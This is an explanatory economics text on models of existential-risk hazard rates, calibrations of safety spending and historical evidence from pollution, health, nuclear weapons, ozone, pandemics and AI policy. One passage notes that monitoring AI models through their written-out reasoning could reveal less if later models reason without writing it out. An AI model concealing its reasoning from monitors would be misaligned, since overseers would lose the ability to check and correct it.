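Economists usually measure the value of a statistical life. They ask people what they would pay for a small reduction in their risk of dying, often 1 in 10,000 a year, or look at how much more employers pay for dangerous work. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to reduce their risk by 1 in 10,000, the value of a statistical life is $10 million.

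Estimates of how much the value of a statistical life rises with income vary widely. Viscusi and Aldy (2003) reviewed studies from many countries and found that it rises by only 0.5% to 0.6% for each 1% rise in income. Costa and Kahn (2004) followed the extra pay for dangerous jobs in the United States from 1940 to 1980 and found a rise of 1.5% to 1.7%, which implies a γ between about 1.25 and 1.5. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, notes that income per person and the value of a statistical life are both about half as high in Europe as in the United States, which suggests a rise of about 1%.

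A figure of 1% or less conflicts with the utility function for any value of γ, because the function implies that richer people value life more relative to their consumption. Such a figure would make sense if the consumption level at which life is barely worth living rose along with living standards. A richer society would then have little more reason to protect itself than a poorer one. The comparison between Europe and the United States is rough, however, partly because American agencies rely mainly on wage data and European agencies on surveys.

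Even a perfect measure of this kind would concern small risks to individuals. Chevalier points out that applying it to extinction assumes that losing everyone is exactly as bad as the sum of the individual deaths. Actual spending on asteroid defence suggests a much lower valuation. Chevalier roughly estimates that $3 billion of American spending lowered the chance of a devastating strike over ten years by 12 in a million. For 340 million people, that is about 4,100 expected lives saved, at about $0.75 million each. The benchmark in Jones's work on AI risk is ten times higher. People may care less about extinction than the sum implies, or they may be bad at judging tiny probabilities.

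### What safety spending implies about β

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley claim that $400 billion of well-chosen spending over ten years would lower the risk of catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points, from 1.85%. Trammell and Aschenbrenner calculate β from this claim in an appendix to the 2024 version of their paper.

The spending would leave at most this share of the risk:

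1 − 0.1/1.85 ≈ 0.946

World consumption is about $72.5 trillion a year. If it grows by 2% a year and the interest rate is 5%, ten years of consumption are worth

72.5 × (1 − e^(−0.3)) / 0.03 ≈ $626 trillion

in today's money. Giving up $0.4 trillion of this leaves 99.936%. Since the hazard rate is proportional to x^β,

β ≥ log(0.946) / log(0.99936) ≈ 87

If β were 87 and stayed constant, giving up 1% of consumption would remove 58% of the hazard, compared with 2% when β is 2. Suppose the future is worth 210 years of consumption, as in year 75 of the simulation, and the current hazard rate is 0.1% a year. The planner would immediately give up about 3% of consumption and remove about 94% of the hazard if β were 87. With β at 2, the planner does nothing for another 25 years.

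### Weaknesses of the calibration

The 1.85% comes from Ord's estimates for the next century: 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. Shulman and Thornley combine these into a 17% risk and spread it evenly over ten decades. They define a catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, whereas Trammell and Aschenbrenner apply the estimates to existential catastrophe. β depends only on the proportional reduction in risk, but that reduction may differ between the two kinds of catastrophe. Nuclear war contributes more than a quarter of the total, yet Ord puts its existential risk at only about 0.1% per century.

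Shulman and Thornley's figure of 0.1 points for the reduction is a judgment. They ask readers to imagine many worlds that resemble ours as far as anyone can tell, and claim that the spending would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. They consider this a low bar and think 0.5 points is a better estimate, which would raise β to about 490.

Their budget also makes the higher figure harder to accept. About 94% of the costs they list are for defence against biological threats, including $122 billion for a network to monitor American waterways and wastewater for new pathogens. They allow at most $10 billion each for AI and nuclear weapons. Engineered pandemics account for about 0.3 points of the 1.85% risk, so even if the biological measures eliminated that risk, at least 0.2 points of the 0.5-point reduction would have to come from the other $20 billion.

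The calibration also covers only a tiny sacrifice, at a time when many cheap measures are still available. If each further sacrifice of the same size removed as much of the original hazard, none would be left once people had given up 1.2% of their consumption. Returns must therefore diminish at some point, which is Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main conclusion from the exercise. They write that this conclusion would hold even if the estimate were wrong by three orders of magnitude, but it would hold only for errors up to a factor of about 85. They also acknowledge that the calculation does not show whether β is constant.

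Jones makes a much less optimistic guess about spending on AI safety. In the main case of the March 2025 paper, spending can remove at most half of the risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. For spending spread over ten years, this implies a β that starts at about 3.5 and falls as spending rises. It is about 1.5 at 15.8% of GDP, the spending level that Jones finds best, and drops below 1 once spending passes about 22%.

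The table compares the values of β that different assumptions imply. The last row applies the same method to Chevalier's figures and covers only the danger from asteroids.

| Basis | Initial β |
|---|---|
| Jones, main case for AI | 3.5 |
| Shulman and Thornley, 0.1 points, cost compared with American consumption only | 23 |
| The same, cost compared with world consumption | 87 |
| Shulman and Thornley, 0.5 points | 490 |
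| Chevalier, American asteroid defence | 44,000 |

The estimate for asteroids is high because governments had spent almost nothing and the technical problem was well understood. The difference between 23 and 87 matters because a country that pays alone for measures that protect everyone gives up a larger share of its own consumption for the same reduction in risk, so safety looks less worthwhile to its government.

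Better estimates would require evidence on how much a given measure reduces the hazard, and there is very little. In the March paper, Jones thought it plausible that spending 1% more would lower the risk by at least 0.01%. In the July slides, Jones raised this figure to 0.1% and lowered the assumed risk from 1% to 0.1%, which left the recommended spending unchanged. Jones ends the slides by asking what evidence exists on the effectiveness of such spending.

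### Why γ matters more when β is large

After the planner has started to act, multiplying technology by m for a short time multiplies the hazard rate by

m^(−(β−α)(γ−1)/(β+γ−1))

As β grows, (β−α)/(β+γ−1) approaches 1, so the whole expression approaches

m^(−(γ−1))

Both β and α drop out, leaving only γ. The table shows how a brief doubling of technology changes the hazard rate when α is 1.

| β | γ = 0.8 | γ = 1.1 | γ = 1.5 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
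|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | ×1.08 | ×0.97 | ×0.87 | ×0.79 | ×0.71 |
| 10 | ×1.14 | ×0.94 | ×0.74 | ×0.57 | ×0.35 |
| 87 | ×1.15 | ×0.93 | ×0.71 | ×0.51 | ×0.26 |
| Very large | ×1.15 | ×0.93 | ×0.71 | ×0.50 | ×0.25 |

Above a β of about 10, further increases make little difference when γ is 1.5 or less. Raising α from 1 to 5 also makes little difference. With β at 87 and γ at 1.5, it changes the multiplier only from 0.71 to 0.72. Someone who accepts the high estimates of β therefore has more reason to worry about γ than about the exact values of α and β. If γ is 0.8, a high β even makes the short-run result slightly worse, because the planner uses more of the gain for consumption.

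With a high β, however, society gives up much less consumption for safety. When technology doubles and γ is 1.5, the planner cuts x by 1.2% if β is 87, compared with 34% if β is 2. The simulated society therefore gives up more than 97% of its possible consumption partly because the simulation uses a low β.

### Why nobody has measured α

Measuring α would require comparing hazard rates at two levels of technology under the same policy. But nobody can observe the hazard rate, and policy changes along with technology.

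We can infer only the combined effect of technology and policy from beliefs about past hazard rates. Suppose the hazard rate has risen tenfold over 75 years while technology has grown by 2% a year, or about 4.5-fold. If policy stayed the same, α is log(10)/log(4.5), or about 1.5. If policy tightened, α must be higher. With β at 87, a cut in x of just 1% over the whole period would raise the estimate of α to 2.1. A good estimate of α therefore requires knowing both β and how much policy has changed.

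A constant α also fits poorly over long periods. If we extend the simulation back from 1949 with α at 1 and growth at 2%, the human-made hazard in 1849 is about 1 in 31,000 a year. That is 28 times the upper bound on natural extinction risk, at a time when people had no obvious means of destroying humanity. Nuclear weapons probably raised the hazard abruptly, and a smooth function of technology cannot represent that jump.

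Expert estimates often concern a single jump in technology as well. Ord's 10% estimate of existential risk from AI is the product of a 50% chance that human-level AI arrives by 2120 and a 20% chance of existential catastrophe if it does. It does not measure how much the hazard would rise with each 1% improvement in technology.

Forecasts for several dates are more informative. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy 2024) uses a 2022 forecasting tournament with 170 participants, half of them subject experts and half "superforecasters", people with a strong record on short-term questions. They forecast the chance that, by the end of 2030, 2050 and 2100, a pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity within a five-year period. The table shows their median answers as rough yearly risks.

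| Pathogen and group | Until 2030 | 2030–2050 | 2050–2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered, superforecasters | 0.03% | 0.06% | 0.05% |
| Engineered, experts | 0.15% | 0.36% | 0.05% |
| Not engineered, superforecasters | 0.06% | 0.06% | 0.04% |
| Not engineered, experts | 0.13% | 0.21% | 0.07% |

The experts' forecasts for engineered pathogens are weak evidence for an existential risk Kuznets curve, although they have its shape. The experts also expected a smaller rise and fall for non-engineered pathogens. Their forecasts include the effects they expected from vaccines, regulation and other protection, so they do not isolate α. The forecasts are also for a pandemic that kills 1% of humanity, which is very far from extinction.

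According to Clancy, the yearly extinction risk implied by the experts' forecasts is 140 times that implied by the superforecasters'. That disagreement greatly affects how much to spend on safety but need not affect α. If one group's figures were 140 times the other's at every date, both would imply the same percentage change in risk as technology advanced.

Near-misses with nuclear weapons are similarly limited as evidence, because they show that the danger is real but not how likely each was to end in war. Ten close calls in 80 years would mean a yearly risk of war of 0.125% if each had a 1% chance of causing one, and 1.25% if each had a 10% chance. Shulman and Thornley report that Martin Hellman put the yearly risk of war from crises like the one over Cuba between 0.02% and 0.5%, a 25-fold range. Even if we knew the exact risk of war, we would still not know how likely a nuclear war is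 to end in existential catastrophe. Ord's estimates imply a chance of about one in fifty.

To learn about α from close calls, researchers would also need to know how the frequency and danger of close calls change with technology. Counting them is not enough, because better sensors might produce more recorded alarms while making each one less likely to start a war.

### Whether β stays constant

*Existential risk and growth deep dive 2*, a forum post about the 2020 version, calls that version's constant-parameter hazard function a vast simplification that might still turn out to be roughly right. The same objection applies to the 2024 function. Even a good estimate of β today would not be enough, because long-term survival depends on how well safety measures work against technologies that do not yet exist.

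Monitoring AI models is an example of a safety method that can become less effective. Developers can supervise many models partly by reading the reasoning the models write out before answering. If later models could solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, the same amount of monitoring would reveal less.

A fall in β can raise the hazard rate even if society keeps making the same sacrifices, and it raises the rate proportionally more when those sacrifices are larger. Suppose a society gives up 3% of its consumption and β is 87. Policy then holds the hazard at 7% of what it would be without the sacrifice. If new technology lowers β to 70, that figure rises to 12%, so the hazard increases by about two-thirds, on top of any increase through α.

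The time before such a decline became fatal depends heavily on β's starting value. Suppose β halves every time technology doubles, which takes 35 years at 2% growth, and α stays at 1. β would fall to the level of α after about 220 years if it started at 87, and after about 60 years if it started at Jones's 3.5. From then on, putting all new productive capacity into safety would not lower the hazard.

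β could also rise. Gan reports an argument by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, that today's AI models make safety research far more productive than it was a few years ago. Gan considers this a reason for optimism, but not a number that a regulator can rely on. In Gan's main scenario, a month of safety research at the usual share of computing power removes 8.3% of all later hazard. If the true productivity is less than 57% of that, no rule can keep the hazard below the chosen ceiling without delaying AI development by more than a year.

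Even that calculation assumes that what researchers learn from one AI model protects equally well against much stronger ones. If that knowledge becomes less useful as models improve, safety research has to be more productive to give the same protection, and early research may have to be repeated.

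## Whether policy has tightened as technology advanced

However large γ and β are, the hazard rate falls only if governments respond as technology advances. In principle, history can provide an estimate of the response elasticity, η. If x and A change from x₀ and A₀ to x₁ and A₁ over some period, then

η = −log(x₁/x₀) / log(A₁/A₀)

For existential risk, nobody knows how x has changed. If safety efforts grew from nothing in 1949 to 1% of possible consumption today, while technology rose 4.5-fold, then η is about 0.007. With α at 1, that response lowers the hazard rate only if β is above 150. Shulman and Thornley's figures imply a β of either 87, which would make the response too weak, or 490, which would make it more than strong enough.

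A low η does not prove that policy has failed either, because the simulated planner gives up nothing before about year 100. Better-documented dangers can at least show what has made governments act.

### Which kinds of pollution fell with income

According to the environmental Kuznets curve hypothesis, pollution rises with income per person in poor countries and falls with it in rich ones. Gene Grossman and Alan Krueger proposed it in 1991, after critics of a North American trade agreement warned that growth would damage Mexico's environment. They compared air quality in cities around the world and found that sulfur dioxide and dark smoke peaked at incomes of about $4,000 to $5,000 per person.

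Other harms followed different patterns. Nemat Shafik found in 1994 that access to clean water and sanitation improved steadily with income, and that local air pollution peaked at incomes of $3,000 to $4,000. But rivers got dirtier as countries grew richer, and municipal waste and carbon dioxide emissions per person kept rising.

*The environmental Kuznets curve after 25 years* (David Stern, 2015) collects later estimates by Stern's research group. (Nicholas Stern, who gave the 0.1% hazard figure, is a different economist.) The estimates compare average growth rates across 100 to 135 countries over two to four decades. They separate the effect of economic growth from changes that occur over time even without it. The last column of the table, calculated from these estimates, gives the rate of economic growth above which pollution rises in an average country.

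| Pollution | Effect of 1% more income | Yearly change without growth | Growth rate above which it rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide | +0.89% | −0.3% | 0.3% |
| Sulfur dioxide | +0.85% | −1.0% | 1.2% |
| Industrial greenhouse gases | +0.85% | −1.0% | 1.1% |
| Greenhouse gases from farming and land use | +0.45% | −1.5% | 3.4% |
| Fine particles in the air | about 0 | −0.2% | unclear |

The first four rows are for emissions per person, and the last is for concentrations in the air people breathe. The yearly changes for carbon dioxide and fine particles are too small to distinguish from zero.

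If we treat emissions like the hazard rate, the effect of income in the table corresponds to α − βη. For carbon dioxide it is 0.89, so if α is 1, βη is only 0.11, far below the break-even value of 1. We cannot estimate β and η separately from these data, because a strict policy that relies on expensive methods could produce the same figure as a lax one that relies on cheap methods.

Sulfur emissions resemble the earlier example in which safety depends on the date. They fall over time, but economic growth raises them. Stern suggests that cleaner methods can outweigh the effect of growth in rich countries partly because those countries grow slowly, while emissions rise in fast-growing middle-income countries.

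Growth is estimated to start reducing carbon dioxide emissions at an income of $2.6 million per person, with a standard error of $9.2 million. The estimate is about $101,000 for sulfur and about $7,000 for fine particles, though later work found that growth reduces fine-particle emissions only at very high incomes.

### Why the curve is hard to establish

Results for the same pollutant vary greatly with the countries included. Stern and Michael Common found that sulfur emissions peaked at an income of $9,000 per person in a sample of rich countries, but at more than $100,000 when they included countries with a wider range of incomes. William Harbaugh and colleagues re-examined an updated version of Grossman and Krueger's data and found that modest changes in the sample or the equation could move the peaks or remove them.

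Income and pollution also both drift over time, which can make unrelated series appear connected. Tom Verbeke and Marc De Clercq generated many artificial series with no relationship between them and still found a "Kuznets curve" in 40% of cases. In real data, countries usually get richer over time, so researchers have to assume how much of the change in pollution comes from time and how much from income.

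More data have not settled whether the environmental Kuznets curve exists. Leal and Marques (2022), in *The evolution of the environmental Kuznets curve hypothesis assessment*, reviewed more than 200 articles and found that the results depend on the form of the equation. One paper claimed conclusive evidence of a curve for carbon dioxide, but its average turning point was an income of $378,000 per person, far above that of any country.

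Theory also suggests that a falling curve needs more than a high γ. In a standard model that Stern describes, growth lowers pollution only if

γ > 1/σ

where σ measures how easily producers can replace polluting inputs with other inputs. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's basic hazard function corresponds to a σ of 1, which gives their familiar threshold of γ = 1. If safety is harder to substitute for and σ is 0.5, γ has to be above 2. So even good evidence that γ is 1.5 would not guarantee a strong enough response to every kind of danger.

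### Local and global harms

Smoke harms people who live nearby and can vote for a cleaner city, but most of the benefit from a country's carbon cuts goes to people elsewhere, as in the earlier example of four countries. This difference helps explain why carbon dioxide emissions have not fallen the way smoke has.

Pollution in city air can fall without much help from policy. As countries develop, factories and people often spread out from crowded city centres, so air in the centres can improve while national emissions are still rising. Moving factories abroad, however, seems to explain little of the fall in rich countries' emissions. Research that Stern reviews attributes most reductions to better methods, especially equipment and processes designed to cut emissions.

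Poor countries can adopt these methods before they become rich. Many had cut the lead in their petrol by the early 1990s, soon after most rich countries. Stern notes that such early action conflicts with the income threshold in Stokey's model. It also conflicts with Trammell and Aschenbrenner's basic model.

In 1995, Kenneth Arrow and colleagues objected to the policy of growing first and cleaning up later because it assumes that the damage is reversible enough to repair, which is not true of extinction.

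### Spending on health

The growth of health spending fits the wealth argument better. Americans spent 5.2% of their resources on health in 1950 and 15.4% in 2000. In 2007, Robert Hall and Charles Jones attributed this rise to the same idea behind the wealth argument, that extra consumption matters less to people as they get richer. Their model predicted that the best share for health would probably exceed 30% by the middle of this century.

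Clancy cites evidence from Jones's 2016 paper, *Life and Growth*, that the health share of research spending has also risen. Clancy also cites a 2023 study by Singla, which found that the cost of complying with major American health, safety and environmental rules has risen sharply since 1970.

Comparing health spending with the break-even condition here assumes that all of it counts as a sacrifice for safety. The last column shows how large β would have to be for such a response to offset technology if α is 1. The health shares in the second row come from official American accounts, which define health spending more narrowly than Hall and Jones do.

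| American health spending | Share of output | Rise in output per person | η | β needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950–2000 | 5.2% to 15.4% | ×3.1 | 0.10 | 10 |
| 2010–2023 | 17.2% to 17.6% | ×1.24 | 0.02 | 45 |

Even the large rise before 2000 would be much too weak at a β of 2, which requires an η of 0.5. At a β of 87, both responses would be strong enough. But the health share has hardly risen since 2010, although incomes grew by about a quarter, which is early evidence against the forecast of 30%.

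Income may not have caused most of the earlier rise either. Daron Acemoglu, Amy Finkelstein and Matthew Notowidigdo studied the American South, where rises in the oil price made some areas richer than others. They estimated in 2013 that hospital spending rose by about 0.7% for each 1% rise in local income. At that rate, growing wealth would reduce the share of income that goes to health. Even the upper end of their range, 1.1%, could explain only a small part of the increase. New treatments and the spread of insurance are other plausible causes. However, a richer country may also invent more treatments for everyone, and a local comparison would miss that effect.

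Health care also differs from existential safety in who benefits. A patient who pays for heart surgery receives nearly all of the benefit, but a taxpayer who pays to prevent an engineered pandemic protects billions of other people. Governments will therefore probably do less about shared dangers than people's willingness to pay for their own health suggests.

### Nuclear weapons

The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads at the peak in 1986 and has about 12,000 today. Rising wealth does not explain the timing of this decline, although the overall pattern looks like a Kuznets curve. The American stockpile fell from 22,217 warheads in 1989 to 11,511 in 1993, while output per person barely rose. Russia also made deep cuts in the 1990s, when its economy shrank by about 40%.

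The end of the Cold War explains these cuts much better, because it reduced the demand for weapons and made treaties and inspections easier to agree on. Earlier safety measures had followed a shock. In 1963, the year after the Cuban Missile Crisis, the two superpowers set up a hotline and banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere.

Scrapping weapons also saves money in the long run, so it need not lower x, and the measured η could be zero even though the danger fell. Some later changes moved away from disarmament. China's arsenal grew from roughly 300 warheads in 2019 to about 600 in 2025, and New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons, expired in February 2026.

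The number of warheads is only a rough guide to the hazard. The chance of war also depends on how many countries have weapons and how quickly they can launch them. If a few thousand warheads could cause as much lasting damage as tens of thousands, the cuts may have reduced the existential hazard much less than they reduced the number of warheads.

### The ozone layer

Governments have been most successful at controlling the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, although the harm was global. In 1985, British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica. Two years later, countries agreed to the Montreal Protocol, and they have since phased out about 99% of the chemicals it controls. According to a 2022 scientific assessment, the layer over Antarctica should return to its 1980 condition around 2066.

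Cooperation was unusually easy because protection was cheap. In the late 1980s, the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the controls would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it $3,575 billion in benefits if other countries joined. The agency estimated that the United States would gain $1,363 billion even if it acted alone, so a government that considered only its own country's interests still had ample reason to act.

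The cost was less than half a percent of one year's American output, spread over decades. In the model's terms, η was very small and β was very large, because manufacturers could make substitutes cheaply. Wealth did affect the details, since poorer countries got ten more years to comply and richer ones paid into a fund to help them.

The ozone case therefore shows that self-interested governments can deal with a global danger. But it is encouraging for AI only if developers can find comparably cheap safety measures that others can check. Carbon dioxide emissions are also a global problem covered by a treaty, but they kept rising for decades because fossil fuels were much harder to replace than ozone-depleting chemicals.

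### Preparing for the next pandemic

COVID-19 shocked governments and gave them a strong economic reason to prepare. The International Monetary Fund estimated in 2022 that the pandemic would cost the world economy $13.8 trillion by the end of 2024. Yet Congress did not approve the Biden administration's request for $88 billion over five years to prepare for future pandemics.

International funding for pandemic preparedness also fell short. The World Bank and the World Health Organization estimated that it needed to rise by $10.5 billion a year, but a new Pandemic Fund raised only about $2 billion in its first few years. In May 2025, countries adopted a pandemic agreement but left the difficult rules on sharing pathogens and the resulting vaccines for later negotiation. The United States took no part in the final agreement and left the World Health Organization in January 2026.

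Vaccine technology has improved more than vaccine policy. Regulators authorized the first mRNA vaccines for COVID-19 less than a year after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. But in August 2025 the US government cancelled about $500 million of projects to develop mRNA vaccines.

Spending rose sharply during the pandemic and then met political resistance, which is hard to reconcile with a planner who tightens policy steadily as society grows richer. But the pandemic did not test the response to extinction risk, and some spending on ordinary health, such as disease monitoring, also protects against the worst pandemics.

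### The pace of AI

AI is the hardest test of whether policy can keep up. METR, which evaluates AI models, measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take on tasks that the model completes half the time. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that time horizons on mainly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models had reached up to 27 hours, compared with about an hour in March 2025. In January, METR (2026) had estimated a doubling time of about 4.3 months for models since 2023, and 6.5 months over the whole record.

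Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarizes METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's own contribution to research probably explains most of the acceleration. Outsiders cannot fully check this because the company redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

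If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow about a hundredfold in the two years a law might take to pass and apply. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and the Act came into force in August 2024. Its duties for high-risk systems were due to begin in August 2026 and August 2027, but an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028, *The National Law Review* reported. At the same doubling time, time horizons would grow about 22-fold during the first, 16-month delay.

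The delayed duties mostly concern uses such as hiring, credit and critical infrastructure, so the delay is better evidence about the speed of lawmaking than about existential safety. The Act's separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. They require developers to assess and reduce large-scale risks.

In the United States, federal policy first loosened. In January 2025, President Trump revoked a 2023 order that required developers of the most powerful AI models to report their safety tests to the government. California and New York later passed laws that require large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. These laws are a response, but they mainly require developers to disclose information, so they lower x very little.

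### Calls to slow down

Support for a stronger response grew quickly in September 2026. Dario Amodei called for "pacing the frontier", or slowing the development of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions can catch up. Fudenberg and Koh report that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support. In an open letter, over 1,300 computer scientists asked the US government to back international work on the necessary tools. Critics warned that government intervention might mainly protect the leading companies from competition.

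On 30 November, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office said that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. Burnham has since indicated that these international principles should come before a British AI bill.

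None of this raises η until someone gives something up. Companies could support a coordinated slowdown and still race until it begins, as the models of rivalry predict. The proposals also responded to a rapid change in AI while incomes hardly changed, so they are weak evidence that wealth leads to caution.

The public seems to want more than governments have done. In a survey of 1,330 American adults in early 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 65% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans. A September poll in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Neither result shows how much consumption people would give up for safety.

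### What economists mean by AI risk

Economists have also called for action, though often on other dangers. In July 2026, hundreds signed an open letter stating that institutions "must act now" on AI, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026). They were concerned that AI could transform the economy and put many people out of work.

In September, the University of Chicago's Clark Center polled its panel of finance experts on AI risk. The accompanying column, Clark Center Forum's *AI Risks* (2026), begins with the public debate about extinction but soon turns to overvalued shares and the concentration of investment. The Center asked the experts whether the amount of money invested in AI puts the wider economy at risk, and about circular financing, in which suppliers of computer chips lend to the companies that buy them.

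Chicago Booth Review's *Does the Economy Have Too Much Riding on AI?* quotes experts who disagreed on both questions. Steve Kaplan agreed that the economy was probably at risk but thought the expected benefits made the gamble very favourable. John Cochrane disagreed because he saw more serious dangers in events that strike many industries at once, such as war. Darrell Duffie thought circular financing made the system more fragile, while Jonathan Parker thought it kept losses away from banks and pension funds.

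A financial crash is survivable, so these answers don't show how much the same economists would pay to prevent extinction. In a May speech on the Australian Treasury (2026) website, the economist and politician Andrew Leigh suggested that economists have neglected the subject because their standard tools suit small changes and risks with a price, and they are less comfortable with unlikely events of enormous scale.

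The column also reports a Goldman Sachs forecast that AI investment in the United States will rise from 1.8% of output in 2026 to 2.8% in 2028. If safety efforts grew only in proportion to that investment, they would still be a very small share of the economy.

### Measuring the response to AI

Any estimate of η for AI depends heavily on how we measure technology. Suppose new safety rules cost 0.1% of consumption. If we measure technology by output per person, and that rises by 3% over the same period, η is about 0.03. But if we measure it by time horizons, which rose about 27-fold in 20 months, η is only 0.0003.

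Neither figure is wrong, because α also depends on the choice of index. A 1% rise in output might increase the hazard rate far more than a 1% rise in time horizons. To judge whether the policy response is strong enough, we would need to measure α, β and η with the same index, and nobody has done so for AI.

### Learning from dangers that people survive

In each of the more successful cases, people could detect the damage while there was still time to act. City residents breathed the smoke, and scientists measured the ozone hole. To prevent an existential catastrophe, governments would have to act on forecasts, near misses or smaller disasters. Their record of responding to visible harm may overstate how well they will respond to the risk of a catastrophe that has never happened.

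Humanity's survival so far is weak evidence about policy. Over 75 years, the chance of survival is about 93% at a hazard rate of 0.1% a year and 69% at 0.5%. Survival therefore favours the lower rate by only about 1.35 to 1, even if we ignore that nobody would be here to study a failure. Countries also share one existential hazard, so researchers cannot compare safe countries with unsafe ones as they do for smoke.

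Reducing individual dangers might not lower the total hazard either, if new ones keep appearing. Stern observes that the mix of air pollution has shifted from particles to sulfur and nitrogen oxides and then to carbon dioxide. Suppose every new danger rises and falls along its own Kuznets curve, adding 0.05 to cumulative risk before policy removes it. The hazard rate then averages 0.1% a year if one such danger appears every 50 years, and 0.2% if one appears every 25 years.

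## How the models are used in judging existential risk

Philosophers and economists use models of the hazard rate to judge how much good people can do by lowering existential risk today, how much to spend on safety, and whether to speed up science. The benefit of lowering the risk today depends on how large the hazard will be later, because surviving the present danger gains people little time if new dangers keep replacing old ones.

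### Why safety today is worth more if the future is safe

Many people who work on existential risk believe that the risk this century is high, and that reducing it has astronomical value because it would protect a vast future. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad (2023) argues that the first belief undermines the second.

Thorstad begins with a simple model that comes from Ord. Every century of human life has the same value, v, and carries the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the future is then

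v(1 − r)/r

If the risk r is 20% in every century, the future is worth only four centuries. Getting through this century is worth five centuries of life, this one and four more on average. Suppose people cut this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, and later risks stay the same. The two extra percentage points of survival are worth a tenth of a century. If the risk is 2% in every century, getting through this one is worth fifty centuries, but cutting this century's risk by a tenth adds only 0.2 percentage points of survival, which is again worth a tenth of a century.

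Even removing all of this century's risk would add only one century's worth of value. Halving the risk in every century, from 20% to 10%, would raise the value of the future from four centuries' worth to nine, a large gain but not an astronomical one.

The result changes if humanity is living through what the astronomer Carl Sagan called a "time of perils", when the risk is temporarily high and then drops to a very low level. The table gives Thorstad's values, in centuries of human life, for cutting this century's risk by one-tenth. These values are based on a risk of 20% per century during the dangerous period.

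| Length of dangerous period | Later risk of 1% per century | Later risk of 0.1% | Later risk of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 1.6 | 16 | 160 |
| 5 centuries | 0.9 | 8.3 | 82 |
| 10 centuries | 0.4 | 2.8 | 27 |
| 20 centuries | 0.1 | 0.4 | 3 |
| 50 centuries | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The value of reducing existential risk is large only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is tiny. Thorstad sees little reason to expect both. Future technology will probably be more powerful than today's, so the argument for worrying about this century seems to apply even more strongly to later ones.

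But a safe future can matter even if it is unlikely. Someone who gives a 10% chance to the top right-hand case, and otherwise expects the risk to stay at 20% forever, should value the cut at about 16 centuries. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, makes a similar point about constant hazards. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thought that Stern's figure of 0.1% a year was at least ten times too high. If 0.1% and 0.01% are equally likely, the expected length of the future is 5,500 years. This is the same as under a known constant hazard of about 0.018% a year, which is much closer to 0.01% than to 0.1%.

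Thorstad also mentions advanced AI only in a footnote. In the comments on Harris's *Summary* (2023) of the paper, the reader Larks objected that AI is the main reason most people believe in a time of perils, since a well-designed AI might manage all the other dangers. Another commenter, titotal, replied that this hope is unproven. Wei Dai suggested that risk will fall once people have invented nearly everything possible, because they can then defend against every known threat without new ones appearing, but put the chance that some threat has no affordable defence at perhaps 20%.

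Wei Dai's argument is in tension with the wealth argument. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, the hazard rate stops falling once technology stops advancing, so it would have to be practically zero by then.

### Whether economic growth can end the time of perils

Thorstad calls Aschenbrenner's 2020 model one of the best arguments for a time of perils, but raises three objections to it.

In the model, danger comes from consumption, while people who expect a catastrophe mostly fear technologies such as AI and engineered viruses. Thorstad sees no reason to assume that a result about consumption also holds for technology.

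Moving workers and scientists into safety work may also fail to make people safe. Preventing asteroid impacts, for example, would require a way to deflect asteroids. Ord and others fear that someone could use the same technology to steer an asteroid towards Earth, and that this risk is greater than that of a natural impact.

Finally, the 2020 model assumes that society divides its resources in the best way. Real countries prefer to leave shared dangers for others to deal with, and elections reward quick results.

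Trammell and Aschenbrenner write in a footnote to their 2024 version that they believe their new model is robust to Thorstad's criticism. They are right about the first objection, because the hazard rate now depends directly on technology and they prove their results for that case.

The new model does not answer the second objection, because it assumes that giving up consumption lowers the hazard and that β is greater than α. If protective technologies often create new dangers, as asteroid deflection might, β could be too low, and the model gives no evidence about β's value.

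Their answer to the third objection is stronger than it looks, although it still relies on a planner. Thorstad considers whether a united humanity would be much safer and points out that several countries already hold at least 5% of the world's population. Uniting humanity would multiply the number of people their decision-makers care about by at most 20, which Thorstad thinks is far too little. In the 2024 model, with the simulation's parameters, a government that counts only a twentieth of what is at stake allows a hazard rate about 11 times the planner's. But that rate still falls in the long run, as in the earlier example of four countries, unless governments become more selfish as technology spreads.

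The simulated time of perils is also very long. The risk is about 14% over the century after year 75, and it takes roughly 13 centuries to fall to 0.1% per century. At a constant 20% per century, humanity would have about a 5% chance of lasting that long. In the simulation, the risk declines throughout, so the chance of surviving forever is 65%. The cumulative risk during the dangerous period therefore matters more than the period's length.

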